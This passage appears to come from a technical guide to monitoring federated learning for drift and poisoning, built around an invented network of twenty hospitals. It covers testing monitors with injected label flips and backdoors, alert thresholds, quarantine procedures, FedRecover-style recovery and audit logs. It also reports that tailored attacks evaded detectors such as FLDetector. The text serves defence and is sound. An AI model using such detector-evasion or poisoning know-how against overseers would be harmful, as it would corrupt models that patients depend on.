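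The twenty hospitals would probably not want to upload their X-rays, even encrypted. They could instead keep training locally and send encrypted updates to a published program running in trusted hardware on the server. (Meta has already used such hardware to combine updates from phones, according to Daly and colleagues.) The program could compute the length and cosine of each hospital's update, track each hospital's history, and release only the combined update and the name of any hospital it flags. That would restore most of the detectors that secure aggregation rules out. The hospitals would have to agree in advance on when the program may name one of them, because differential privacy can't cover an alert that identifies a single client.

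## Testing the monitor before relying on it

Before the hospitals let the monitor identify one of them as the source of drift or poisoning, they should measure how often it identifies the wrong one. Past incidents help little with this because nobody knows for certain when a real drift or attack began. The operator has to introduce drift and attacks deliberately in a copy of the training run and check what the monitor reports.

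### A test with known changes

For the twenty hospitals in the invented example, the test could work as follows:

1. **Record clean runs.** The operator trains several models on data that the hospitals have checked by hand, and stores the shared model and the random seeds for every round. Some of these runs are for setting thresholds and the rest are for testing them.
2. **Add known drift.** From round 100, a script changes the contrast and noise of hospital 7's images. In other runs, it applies a stricter criterion for pneumonia to hospital 9's labels.
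3. **Add known corruption.** The script flips a known share of hospital 12's labels, or swaps two diagnosis codes as a faulty upgrade might.
4. **Add both at once,** first in different hospitals and then in the same one.
5. **Vary the size, the onset and the number of hospitals.** The changes should get smaller until the monitor misses them. Some should start early, while the loss is still falling quickly.

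For each test, the operator retrains from the last clean round with the same seeds. Editing stored updates isn't enough, because a bad update changes the shared model and therefore every hospital's later updates.

Step 4 is necessary because a drifting client can hide an attacker. FedNIA, for example, removes clients whose error is more than two standard deviations above the round's average. Suppose hospital 12 is an attacker with an error of 3, and the other nineteen hospitals each have an error of 1. The threshold is 1.97, so FedNIA removes hospital 12. But if a new scanner raises hospital 7's error to 6, the threshold rises to 3.65, so FedNIA removes hospital 7, which is honest, and keeps the attacker. Testing drift and attacks separately, as SLVR does, can't reveal this problem.

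Testing three kinds of change at three sizes, three onsets and three numbers of hospitals makes 81 settings. With ten repeats of 50 rounds for each setting, the tests would take more than four and a half years at one round an hour, so most of them have to run in a simulation, for instance with a public X-ray dataset divided among twenty simulated hospitals. The operator can then repeat a few on the real network, where a hospital trains a second copy of the model on altered data and the server excludes that copy's update from the merge.

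### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Rounds from the change to the first alarm for that client | Leaving out runs without an alarm makes a weak monitor look fast |
| False alarms | Alarms for unchanged clients per 1,000 client-rounds | One unusual client may account for most of them |
| Missed cases | Share of changed clients with no alarm within, say, 50 rounds | The result depends on the sizes of change in the test |
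| Harm before the alarm | Accuracy lost compared with the clean run | A backdoor costs almost no accuracy |
| Drift labelled as an attack | Share of drifting clients that the monitor reports as poisoned | A monitor that never reports poisoning gets a perfect score |

Suppose monitor A detects all ten test attacks after eight rounds each, while monitor B detects only the four easiest, after three rounds each. B has the shorter average delay if the operator counts only detected attacks. If each missed attack counts as 50 rounds, B's average rises to about 31 rounds, while A's stays at eight.

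A client-round is one client taking part in one round. The CUSUM from the section on drift raises one false alarm per 940 rounds for each client, or 1.06 per 1,000 client-rounds. With twenty hospitals, that is about one every two days. Ten clean runs of 500 rounds contain 100,000 client-rounds and should produce about 106 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The operator should also calculate the rate for each hospital. If 60 of the 106 alarms concern hospital 3, the children's hospital, its rate is 12 per 1,000.

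Estimating how often the monitor misses attacks also takes many runs. If it detects an attack in all of 30 independent runs, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

To measure harm, let $s$ be the round in which the change starts and $a$ the round of the alarm. The operator adds up the gap in accuracy between the clean run and the test run:

$$H = \sum_{t=s}^{a} \bigl(A_t^{\text{clean}} - A_t^{\text{test}}\bigr)$$

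If accuracy is 2 percentage points lower for six rounds, $H$ is 12. For a backdoor, the operator should record the attack success rate instead. In the drift runs, much of the harm may come after the alarm, if the operator responds by excluding an honest hospital.

The operator should calculate $H$ for each class as well as overall. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was ten times as common as each of the others. An attack reduced overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, but accuracy averaged across the classes fell from 52% to 27%.

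### How the share of attackers changes the meaning of a flag

A detector that looks excellent in a test can be wrong most of the time in use. Let $\pi$ be the share of clients that are malicious, $d$ the share of malicious clients that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest clients that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For a detector that catches 95% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the results for 100,000 clients are:

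| Malicious clients | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. Many published tests correspond to the first row, since Khan and colleagues describe 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark. An operator who expects 0.1% of clients to be malicious shouldn't rely on the share of correct flags from such a test, but can recalculate it from $d$ and $f$. For half of the flags to be correct at 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.095% of honest clients. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would have to test about 3,150 honest clients without a false flag.

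It also matters whether $f$ refers to a round or a whole training run. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest clients in every round, it raises four or five false flags a day across nineteen honest hospitals. If the errors are independent, each honest hospital has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once within 100 rounds.

### Six pitfalls in published tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six common weaknesses in how researchers had tested the defences. They then ran experiments to see how much each weakness matters.

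| Pitfall | How common it is | Effect in the new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only the MNIST handwritten digits | With the trimmed mean, an attack cost less than 1% accuracy on these digits, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Under attack, accuracy on clothing images fell from 80% to 59% as the clients' data became less alike |
| Slow training | About 40% use a slower algorithm than federated averaging | An attack that had cost 15 percentage points on handwritten digits cost only 2 with federated averaging |
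| Small federations | Only 24% test the cross-device setting | In a very large federation, a small share of attackers had no effect even on plain averaging |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | A tailored attack defeated a detector that had looked reliable |
| Averages only | Only 4% report results for individual clients | Under attack, most clients had lower accuracy than the overall figure |

Among these pitfalls, slow training exaggerates the problem rather than the strength of the defence. It gives attackers more rounds to do damage, so a defence looks more necessary than it is.

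The results for FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on its earlier ones, are the most relevant for a monitor. Khan and colleagues added small errors to the features or labels in three datasets. FLDetector still found every attacker without a false alarm on handwritten digits and clothing images. But it found no attackers on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, where honest updates vary more.

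FLDetector did worse against an attack designed to evade it. With federated averaging, it missed every malicious client on three of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed at least two thirds of them and wrongly flagged 13 to 23% of the honest clients. Testing only with random label flips would not reveal such a weakness, so at least one test should come from someone who knows the monitor's rules and is trying to evade it.

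Detection errors also affect how well a poisoned model can be repaired. FedRecover rebuilds the model from stored updates once a detector has identified the attackers. For handwritten digits, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 percentage points below the original. These tests assumed that the detector made no mistakes. When it missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy on a task where the model reached 82% without an attack.

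FedRecover may not be worth using. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication. FedRecover also needs the stored updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes for one experiment on handwritten digits. Khan and colleagues re-tested only three defences, so their results don't show how most of the 50 would perform.

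### The same defences under the same conditions

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, called FLPoison, makes a broader comparison. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with either similar or different data across clients. That makes 2,040 settings. The following table shows average accuracy under the eight model-poisoning attacks, for the training algorithm closer to federated averaging:

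| Defence | Digits, similar clients | Digits, different clients | CIFAR-10, similar clients | CIFAR-10, different clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 45.9% | 29.5% | 54.3% | 44.7% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

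Differences between clients hurt every method here, some much less than others. The paper says that all 17 defences do better when clients have similar data, but its figures contain a few small exceptions. Krum was worse than no defence on the digits. Bucketing did worst in all four columns, perhaps because each attacker spoils a larger share of what Krum compares with bucketing, although it had helped Krum in its developers' experiments.

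FLTrust did best on the digits, but Zhang and colleagues gave its server trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Hospitals considering FLTrust should test it with the reference images they would actually have, since it did worse than plain averaging in Rassou and Gonzalez's wildlife experiment.

On the digits, FLAME kept the average success rate of backdoors and other data poisoning attacks to 6.3% when the clients had similar data. When their data differed, the rate rose to 40.3%, but accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%.

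In the benchmark, as in the hospital network, every client takes part in every round. But the benchmark's clients differ only in how many examples they have and how common each label is. Zhang and colleagues say that differences in features and data quality need more research, and a new scanner causes this kind of difference. The benchmark measures the final model rather than the alarms, so an operator can use it to choose which defences to test, but not to predict detection delay or false alarms.

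### How many attackers to expect

The harm an attack does depends on how many clients the attacker controls. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that most research assumes far too many. Published attacks often involve up to 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. The paper, which has two authors from Google, puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, because the attacker has to break into each phone and avoid detection. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

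When so few clients are malicious, random selection already protects the model. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious phone. In the experiments, attacks at realistic shares reduced accuracy by at most 1% when the server used a robust rule. Limiting the length of each update worked about as well as defences that need more computation. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also greatly reduced the effect of data poisoning.

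Together with the prevalence calculation, this is a good argument for treating phones differently from hospitals. At 0.1% prevalence, about ten of every eleven flags from the example detector would be false, and the server couldn't follow up on an anonymous phone anyway. The operator can apply a limit to every phone without deciding which ones are malicious.

For the hospitals, even one attacker is 5% of the network, 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones. They report that data poisoning is completely ineffective between organisations, even against plain averaging, but they assume that each organisation's data comes from many users. Somebody who can edit hospital 12's whole label database has more control than a few dishonest patients would. They also argue that model poisoning is unlikely between organisations, because contracts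 bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. That is plausible, but they base it on incentives and security rather than experiments.

The paper studies only untargeted attacks. The case for simple defences is much weaker against backdoors on rare inputs, which got past the length limit in tests by Lycklama and colleagues.

Later work partly supports the argument about small shares. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, simulated a language model with about 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow. An attack with 20% malicious clients did serious damage to plain averaging, but one with a small share did none. (The paper puts the harmless share at less than 5% in one place and less than 2% in another.)

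In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients, 1 to 10% of them malicious, and the server selected ten at random each round. The clients differed in data, computing power and connections. Only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms the paper lists include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, so the experiments used plain averaging.

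Several attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions now depended heavily on the dataset. On one tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others mostly failed, but several still had high success rates on images and text. These results don't contradict the 2021 paper, because even 1% is ten times its limit for data poisoning and 100 times its limit for model poisoning.

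Chen and colleagues also show why a test should cover more than the last round. One attack had a high success rate at a particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share, so an operator would probably notice. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, and reporting how much it varies and how much the attack lowers ordinary accuracy. An operator testing a monitor should also record these figures for the rounds before the alarm, since a backdoor that works for ten rounds and then fades could still harm patients if a hospital used the model during that time.

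The study is a preprint with a drafting note still in the text, and it leaves out its incomplete results on untargeted attacks. It also selects clients at random, which makes attacks harder than they would be in the hospital network. A given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five specified rounds in a row, whereas hospital 12 takes part in all of them.

Confirmed incidents would be the best guide to how common attackers are. A search of research papers found no documented case of anyone poisoning a deployed federated system, but the search was narrow and did not cover news reports or incident databases, so a case may well exist. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* mentions tampering with models on internet-connected devices and biased data in healthcare as "real-world examples", but doesn't identify a particular system or event for either.

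The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful one might go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78 to 82% with one. An operator who has never seen the model reach 85% may conclude that the task is hard.

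## Setting alert thresholds and responding to alerts

The right threshold depends on how many alerts staff can investigate. In the invented example, twenty hospitals each send 24 updates a day. Checking five signals per hospital each time gives the operator 2,400 readings a day. With the limit set three standard deviations above the mean, a normally distributed reading has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding it by chance, so the monitor raises about three false alarms a day. If the operator has to phone a busy hospital about each one, staff there will soon stop answering.

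### From a staff budget to a threshold

If the operator runs $C$ charts with $R$ readings each per day and can accept $F$ false alarms a day, each chart needs an average run length without drift of

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{C R}{F}$$

With one cumulative-sum chart per hospital and one false alarm a month, this is 20 × 24 × 30 = 14,400 rounds. Siegmund's approximation then gives the threshold $h$. The table uses an allowance of 0.5, as before:

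| Threshold $h$ | One false alarm across twenty hospitals every | Mean rounds to detect a rise of 1.5 standard deviations | Mean rounds to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 days | 5.7 | 38 |
| 6 | 5 days | 6.7 | 51 |
| 7.7 | 29 days | 8.4 | 79 |
| 9.3 | 146 days | 10 | 110 |

Raising $h$ by one makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of hospital 7's drift by only one round. The added delay is longer for small drifts. Each extra signal also adds false alarms at the same threshold. With five charts per hospital, a threshold of 7.7 gives a false alarm every six days, and returning to one a month requires a threshold of 9.3.

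Real readings often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which makes simple limits on single readings unreliable. If the readings follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy tails, the three-standard-deviation limit gives 14 false alarms a day instead of the three expected for normal readings. Raising the limit to 4.2 standard deviations would reduce false alarms to one a month for normal readings, but the heavy-tailed readings would still produce more than 100 a month.

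### Thresholds from clean runs

The operator can avoid assuming a particular distribution by taking the limit from clean training runs. If a new reading comes from the same distribution as $m$ clean ones, and all are independent, it exceeds the $j$-th highest of them with probability

$$\frac{j}{m+1}$$

Ten clean runs of 500 rounds provide 5,000 readings of each signal for each hospital. Even if the operator sets each limit at the highest clean reading, the 2,400 new readings a day across all signals and hospitals will produce a false alarm about every two days. To reduce that to one a month, the operator would need 72,000 clean readings per signal and hospital, which would take about eight years at one reading an hour. Pooling readings across hospitals would be faster, but hospital 3, the children's hospital, would then cause most of the alarms.

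Persistence rules need less data. The operator can choose a limit that 1% of clean readings exceed and raise an alarm only when two successive readings exceed it. For independent readings, this gives a false alarm about every four days. Requiring three in a row gives one about every 14 months. Such rules filter out isolated glitches well but are slow to detect moderate drift. If readings are normally distributed, hospital 7's rise of 1.5 standard deviations would take 29 rounds on average to produce two high readings in a row, and 146 rounds to produce three.

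The false-alarm rate of a persistence rule also depends on whether successive readings are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, two in a row exceed the 1% limit about 13 times as often as independent readings would, or three times a day across the network. It is safer to replay the complete rule on clean runs, with the readings in their original order, and count the alarms. For the cumulative-sum chart, the operator can record the highest sum that any hospital reaches in each clean run and set $h$ above nearly all of them. This method accounts for heavy tails and correlation, as long as the clean runs resemble live training.

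Because the signals are correlated, one event at a hospital can set off all five charts. The monitor should combine these alarms into one case with one person responsible for it.

Some signals also need separate baselines for different times of day. Bonawitz and colleagues found that, in a mainly US population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time as at the quietest, and that more dropped out during the day. A single participation threshold would either raise an alarm every day or miss a large drop in participation at night. Hospital 4, which X-rays emergency patients at night and scheduled patients during the day, also needs separate baselines for its loss.

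### Graded responses

An alert doesn't have to lead to exclusion. The hospitals could agree on these responses before training starts:

| Response | What the server does | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the reading and continues | The monitor |
| Watch | Keeps the client's recent updates and runs extra tests | The monitor |
| Reduce weight | Counts the client's update at half its normal weight | The monitor for up to 24 rounds, then the duty operator |
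| Quarantine | Leaves the update out, but still sends the client the model and collects its reports | The monitor for up to 24 rounds, then the duty operator |
| Hold the round | Collects the updates but waits before merging them | The monitor for up to an hour, then the duty operator |
| Pause training | Starts no new rounds | The duty operator, who informs the model's owner |
| Restore a checkpoint | Returns to an earlier shared model and discards the later rounds | The model's owner and a clinical lead together |

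Permanent exclusion isn't in the table, because it is a decision for the hospitals jointly rather than for whoever is on duty.

The evidence necessary for a response depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that a client's data are wrong, $c$ the harm from leaving out good data, and $d$ the harm from merging bad data. Quarantine is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+d}$$

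If merging bad data for a day does nine times as much harm as leaving out an honest hospital for a day, the operator should quarantine a hospital whenever the probability that its data is bad exceeds 10%. Permanently excluding a hospital requires much stronger evidence, because the harm is far greater if the hospital is honest.

The operator can impose a temporary quarantine without knowing whether anybody acted on purpose. With hypothetical odds of 50 drifts and five accidental faults for every attack, the suspicious pattern in a hospital's updates has a 10% chance of coming from poisoning and a 49% chance of coming from a fault. The labels therefore have a 59% chance of being wrong, which easily justifies the quarantine but doesn't justify accusing anyone.

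### Automatic actions and human decisions

If training rounds run hourly and the duty operator takes eight hours to respond to an overnight alert, a poisoned client contributes to eight more rounds. The monitor therefore needs to be able to take some actions automatically. These actions should be easy to reverse and should expire unless a person extends them. Someone should also review each one afterwards to catch repeated mistakes, such as quarantining the same honest hospital every week.

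The monitor also needs a limit on how many hospitals it can quarantine at once, which might be two in a network of twenty. If more look suspicious, the cause may be a fault in the server's test data or a change that affects every hospital, so the monitor should hold the round and call the duty operator. The limit also makes it harder for an attacker to get many honest hospitals excluded by provoking false alarms.

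GovTech Singapore's guide to deploying federated learning reserves its strongest responses for conditions that a computer can check. If a client reports that its data have failed validation, the operator should block the run. If training has used up the privacy budget, the operator should halt or pause it and escalate to the model's owner and the data protection officer. Because data drift may be harmless, the guide instead recommends reviewing feature and label distributions and missing values when it occurs.

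People also have to be available to respond to alerts. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* lists on-call staff, incident response and coordination between participants among the needs of a live system, and recommends assigning owners before production starts. Each hospital should therefore name a contact and a deputy who can look at images and labels. The operator should call a phone number on file instead of replying to a message from the hospital, since an attacker may control the account that sent it.

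### Hospitals 7 and 12 from alert to closure

In this invented case history, the monitor starts watching a hospital when the hospital's loss chart passes 5. When the chart passes 7.7, the monitor opens a case and halves the hospital's weight. If the hospital's update also points away from the coordinate-wise median (a cosine below zero), the monitor quarantines the hospital instead of halving its weight.

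| Round | Hospital 7 | Hospital 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Starts using the new scanner | Somebody starts flipping labels |
| 101 | – | The sum reaches 5.3, and the monitor starts watching |
| 103 | – | The sum reaches 10.0 and the cosine is −0.89, so the monitor quarantines the hospital before the merge |
| 105 | The sum reaches 6.3, and the monitor starts watching | The contact is looking for a cause |
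| 107 | The sum reaches 8.4 and the cosine is 0.64, so the monitor halves the hospital's weight | – |
| 109 | The contact reports the new scanner | – |
| 110 | – | The contact has found no innocent cause |
| 112 | The operator restores full weight | – |
| 115 | – | A radiologist finds nine wrong labels among 30 X-rays |
| 118 | – | The model's owner and the clinical lead order a return to an earlier model |

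At hospital 7, the contact names the new scanner, and the equipment records confirm the installation date. The noise in the images changed in the same hour. The operator also tests hospital 7's model at hospital 11, which has used the same scanner for some time, and it works well there. These findings justify restoring hospital 7's full weight.

The operator can't close the case yet, because hospital 7's loss may stay above its old baseline and keep setting off the chart. The operator has to estimate a new baseline, and the average of 24 readings has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, a chart with $h = 7.7$ raises a false alarm every 46 days at this hospital alone instead of every 590. It is therefore better to average several days of readings and use comparisons between hospitals as a safeguard in the meantime. The operator should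 reset the baseline only after confirming the cause, since an attacker could otherwise give an innocent explanation for an alarm and have poisoned data accepted as normal.

At hospital 12, the operator finds no innocent cause, which raises the probability that the labels are wrong to 80% under the same invented odds. The operator then asks a radiologist who didn't enter the labels to check a random sample of 30, and nine are wrong. The hospital's database log shows that a single account had changed hundreds of labels since just before round 100. That is strong evidence of deliberate editing, but it doesn't show who used the account.

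Hospital 12 disables the account, restores the labels from a backup, and then returns in stages. For 24 rounds it trains normally, but the server only tests its updates and doesn't merge them. If the updates look normal, the server merges them at half weight for another 24 rounds, and then at full weight. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* also describes a phased return, starting with technical access, for organisations quarantined after a serious cyber incident. It isn't about federated training and doesn't set binding rules, but the reason for caution is similar.

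Either hospital should be able to appeal. Hospital 7 might object that its new images counted only half for five rounds, or hospital 12 might dispute the radiologist's findings. People who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal and answer by a set deadline. They need to see the readings, the test results and the reasons recorded at the time. A hospital in quarantine should keep receiving the shared model during the appeal, unless there is evidence that it is misusing the model.

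### Choosing the checkpoint

The server merged three poisoned updates from hospital 12, in rounds 100, 101 and 102. To remove them, the operator needs a shared model from before the attack, which the last zero of the cumulative-sum chart helps to find.

For hospital 12, the sum was last at zero in round 97, so the chart's estimate of when the change began is round 98. This is two rounds early because ordinary noise had already lifted the sum a little when the attack began. With normal readings and a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, the estimate is exactly right only about 42% of the time and too late about one time in seven. An early estimate adds only a few rounds of retraining, whereas a late one leaves poisoned updates in the model. The operator should therefore go back a few rounds further than the estimate, unless there is better evidence of when the change began.

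According to the database log, the first edits came just before round 100, so the model from the start of that round is clean. Restoring that model in round 118 means repeating 18 rounds, which takes less than a day, with hospital 7's new images included and hospital 12 excluded.

Repeating the 18 rounds takes little effort compared with the harm a backdoor could do. The three updates from hospital 12 may have done little damage, since each had a weight of 1/20 and 15 rounds without the hospital have followed. Tests on clean images could support that view, but they couldn't rule out a backdoor. Until the repeat is complete, any hospital already using the model on patients should go back to the last approved version.

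The chart is much less useful against a slow attack. If poisoning raises the loss by less than the allowance of 0.5 standard deviations, the sum keeps returning to zero, and its last zero may come long after the attack began. The operator may then have no checkpoint that is both clean and recent.

### Recovery without full retraining

In that situation, the obvious remedy is to remove the attackers and train again from the beginning. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, developed a cheaper method in which the server estimates most of the honest clients' new updates from their old ones. During the original training, the server stores the shared model $\bar w_t$ and each client's update $\bar g_t^i$ in every round. When it trains the recovered model $\hat w_t$, it estimates what client $i$ would now send:

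$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here the updates are gradients, and $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates how the client's gradient changes as the model's parameters change. The server computes this correction from recent rounds in which the client sent a real update. FLDetector uses a similar formula to spot attackers, but with one $H_t$ for all clients. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one $H_t$ could make a recovered model almost as bad as random guessing.

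With the default settings, recovery works as follows:

1. The server removes the detected attackers and returns to the model from the very start of training.
2. In the first 20 rounds, all remaining clients compute real updates.
3. After that, the server estimates the updates, but asks for real ones in every tenth round to correct its errors.
4. If any entry of an estimated update is unusually large, that client computes a real one.
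5. In the last five rounds, all clients compute real updates again.

In one experiment, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier that used the trimmed mean, and the attack succeeded every time. Full retraining and FedRecover both reduced the success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the computing and communication. Reusing the old updates without correction required no work from the clients but produced models close to random guessing. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and worked much worse when those examples had a different mix of classes from the training data.

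Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference between the recovered model and a fully retrained one, $w_t$:

$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t\rVert \le r^t\,\lVert \hat w_0 - w_0\rVert + \frac{1-r^t}{1-r}\,\eta M, \qquad r = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ is the largest error in an estimated update and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Because $r$ is below one, old errors fade and the total stays bounded. The proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, federated averaging and a detector that has found every attacker. Neural networks don't satisfy the first assumption, so the experiments matter more.

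FedRecover's default settings require real updates in 25 rounds, so it wouldn't help hospital 12's network, which has to repeat only 18. It could help if an attack that began on the first day went unnoticed for 2,000 rounds. Without step 4, recovery would then need real updates in 222 rounds. At one round an hour, that would take about nine days instead of 83, plus the server's computing time.

These savings may be smaller in practice. Cao and colleagues usually compare FedRecover with retraining in which each client uses only one small batch of data per round. When each client used 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computing by the clients. Hospitals with powerful computers might prefer to retrain this way. This may also help explain why Khan and colleagues found retraining competitive in their later tests.

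Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover was usually as accurate as full retraining when the detector missed attackers or removed honest clients. But these detection errors also affect retraining, so matching its accuracy doesn't guarantee a good model. With plain averaging, FedRecover was less accurate than retraining when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

FedRecover requires the server to store each hospital's updates. For twenty hospitals training an image classifier with 11 million parameters, at four bytes each, the updates take up about 21 gigabytes a day. Storage is cheap, but anyone who breaks into the server after training could take all the updates and try to infer patient data from them. The server can't use FedRecover if secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

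### Documented practice

The best-documented example of alerting in production is Google's 2019 system for federated training on phones, which has dashboards and automatic alerts. It also gives each training session a short code with one character per event. For example, `-v[]+#` means the phone checked in, downloaded its instructions, started and finished training, and began an upload that the server rejected. Engineers chart how often each code occurs.

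Bonawitz and colleagues describe a group of about 1.5 million sessions in which 75% succeeded, 22% ended in a rejected upload and 2% stopped early. The 22% rejection rate isn't alarming in itself, because the server deliberately selects 130% of the phones it needs, so about 23% will be surplus if all of them finish. With so many sessions, statistical significance is a poor guide for setting thresholds, because a change of just 0.1 percentage points would be about three standard errors but would hardly matter. Bonawitz and colleagues don't publish their thresholds.

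When the process managing a round fails, the system restarts from the result of the last completed round. This protects training from crashes but not from poisoning, because that result may already include poisoned updates.

NVIDIA FLARE has a command for blocking a client organisation. According to NVIDIA's *System Command*, the command disconnects the client and rejects its attempts to rejoin, even after the server restarts, until an administrator lifts the block. The client keeps its certificate, so readmitting it takes only one more command. A block is more drastic than the quarantine described above, because a disconnected hospital can't send the reports and trial updates that the operator needs. A script can issue the command and skip the confirmation prompt, so an operator can easily automate blocking without designing it well.

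NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes machine-readable output for such scripts, and administrator roles limited to a particular study. The release also lets operators follow a site's logs while a job is running. NVIDIA's *Live Log Streaming* adds that this is on by default but each site can opt out, so the operator should check before an incident which hospitals have opted out. FLARE can also send figures on resource use and job events to Prometheus and Grafana. A Flower tutorial (2023) uses the same two programs to monitor system resources in simulations.

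GovTech Singapore's guide comes closest to a complete operating procedure. It calls for dashboards and alarms before the system uses any production data, backups of approved models to return to, and regular recovery drills. However, none of the eight alarms in its table is for suspected poisoning. The most relevant example from banking is *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, a proof of concept that NVIDIA developed with J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada. It uses synthetic data and five simulated banks, all of them honest. The paper recommends a pilot in shadow mode, in which the system runs on real transactions without affecting decisions.

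There is therefore little public evidence on how organisations handle a suspected client. Hospital and bank consortia may have detailed procedures in their contracts and internal manuals, but the published examples above include neither such a procedure nor an account of a real case from alert to readmission. The twenty hospitals would have to test their own rules, and running the monitor in shadow mode for a few weeks would show how many calls it would have caused.

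## Keeping audit logs

An audit log is a lasting record of what happened in training and who decided what, in a form that others can check. Before the operator returns to the model from round 100, somebody has to confirm from the log that the stored file is the model the hospitals received in that round. If hospital 12 appeals, the reviewers need the logged readings from round 103 and the thresholds used then, which may have changed since.

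Many organisations have the pieces of such a record but can't put them together. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe how details of model versions and approvals are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording technical events and human decisions in a single sequence. Their subject is language models, but a federation has the same problem across twenty organisations.

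### What to record

The server can write one record at the end of every round and another whenever a person or a rule takes an action. The record of a round should contain:

- the round number, with start and end times in UTC;
- the versions of the training program, the monitor and its settings;
- which hospitals took part, and the weight of each in the merge;
- every signal value, the thresholds in force and any alerts;
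- a hash of each update, and of the shared model before and after the merge.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

In the invented example, the monitor quarantined hospital 12 in round 103, after the updates had arrived and before the merge. The record of that action might look like this:

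| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Quarantine hospital 12: leave out its update, keep sending it the model |
| Signals | Loss-chart sum 10.0, cosine with the median −0.89, update length 0.85 |
| Thresholds in force | Watch above 5, open a case above 7.7, quarantine if the cosine is also below 0 |
| Responsible | Quarantine rule, version 3, which the hospitals approved before round 1 |
| Expiry | After round 126, unless the duty operator extends it |
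| Participants | Twenty hospitals sent updates, nineteen count in the merge |
| Versions | Training program 1.4, monitor 2.1 |
| Shared model | Hash 5e1f… |
| Hospital 12's update | Hash c07a…, received but not merged |
| Reason | The loss rose and the update points away from the others; cause unknown |
| Related record | Hospital 12 on watch since round 101 |

The reason recorded for a quarantine should include only what the operator knew at the time. When a radiologist finds nine wrong labels in round 115, the operator adds a new record that refers to the original entry and leaves that entry unchanged. Otherwise a later reader couldn't tell whether the monitor's evidence justified the quarantine at the time or somebody added the justification afterwards.

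Log entries for decisions made by people need a little more information. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a rule for a limited time or purpose) and attestations (formal statements that something is true). For each, they record who made the decision, why, what it covers, any conditions, and where to find the supporting documents. For example, when the operator resets the baseline for hospital 7's loss chart, the record should point to the evidence about the new scanner.

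### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log in an ordinary file is easy to edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous hash in the calculation of the next:

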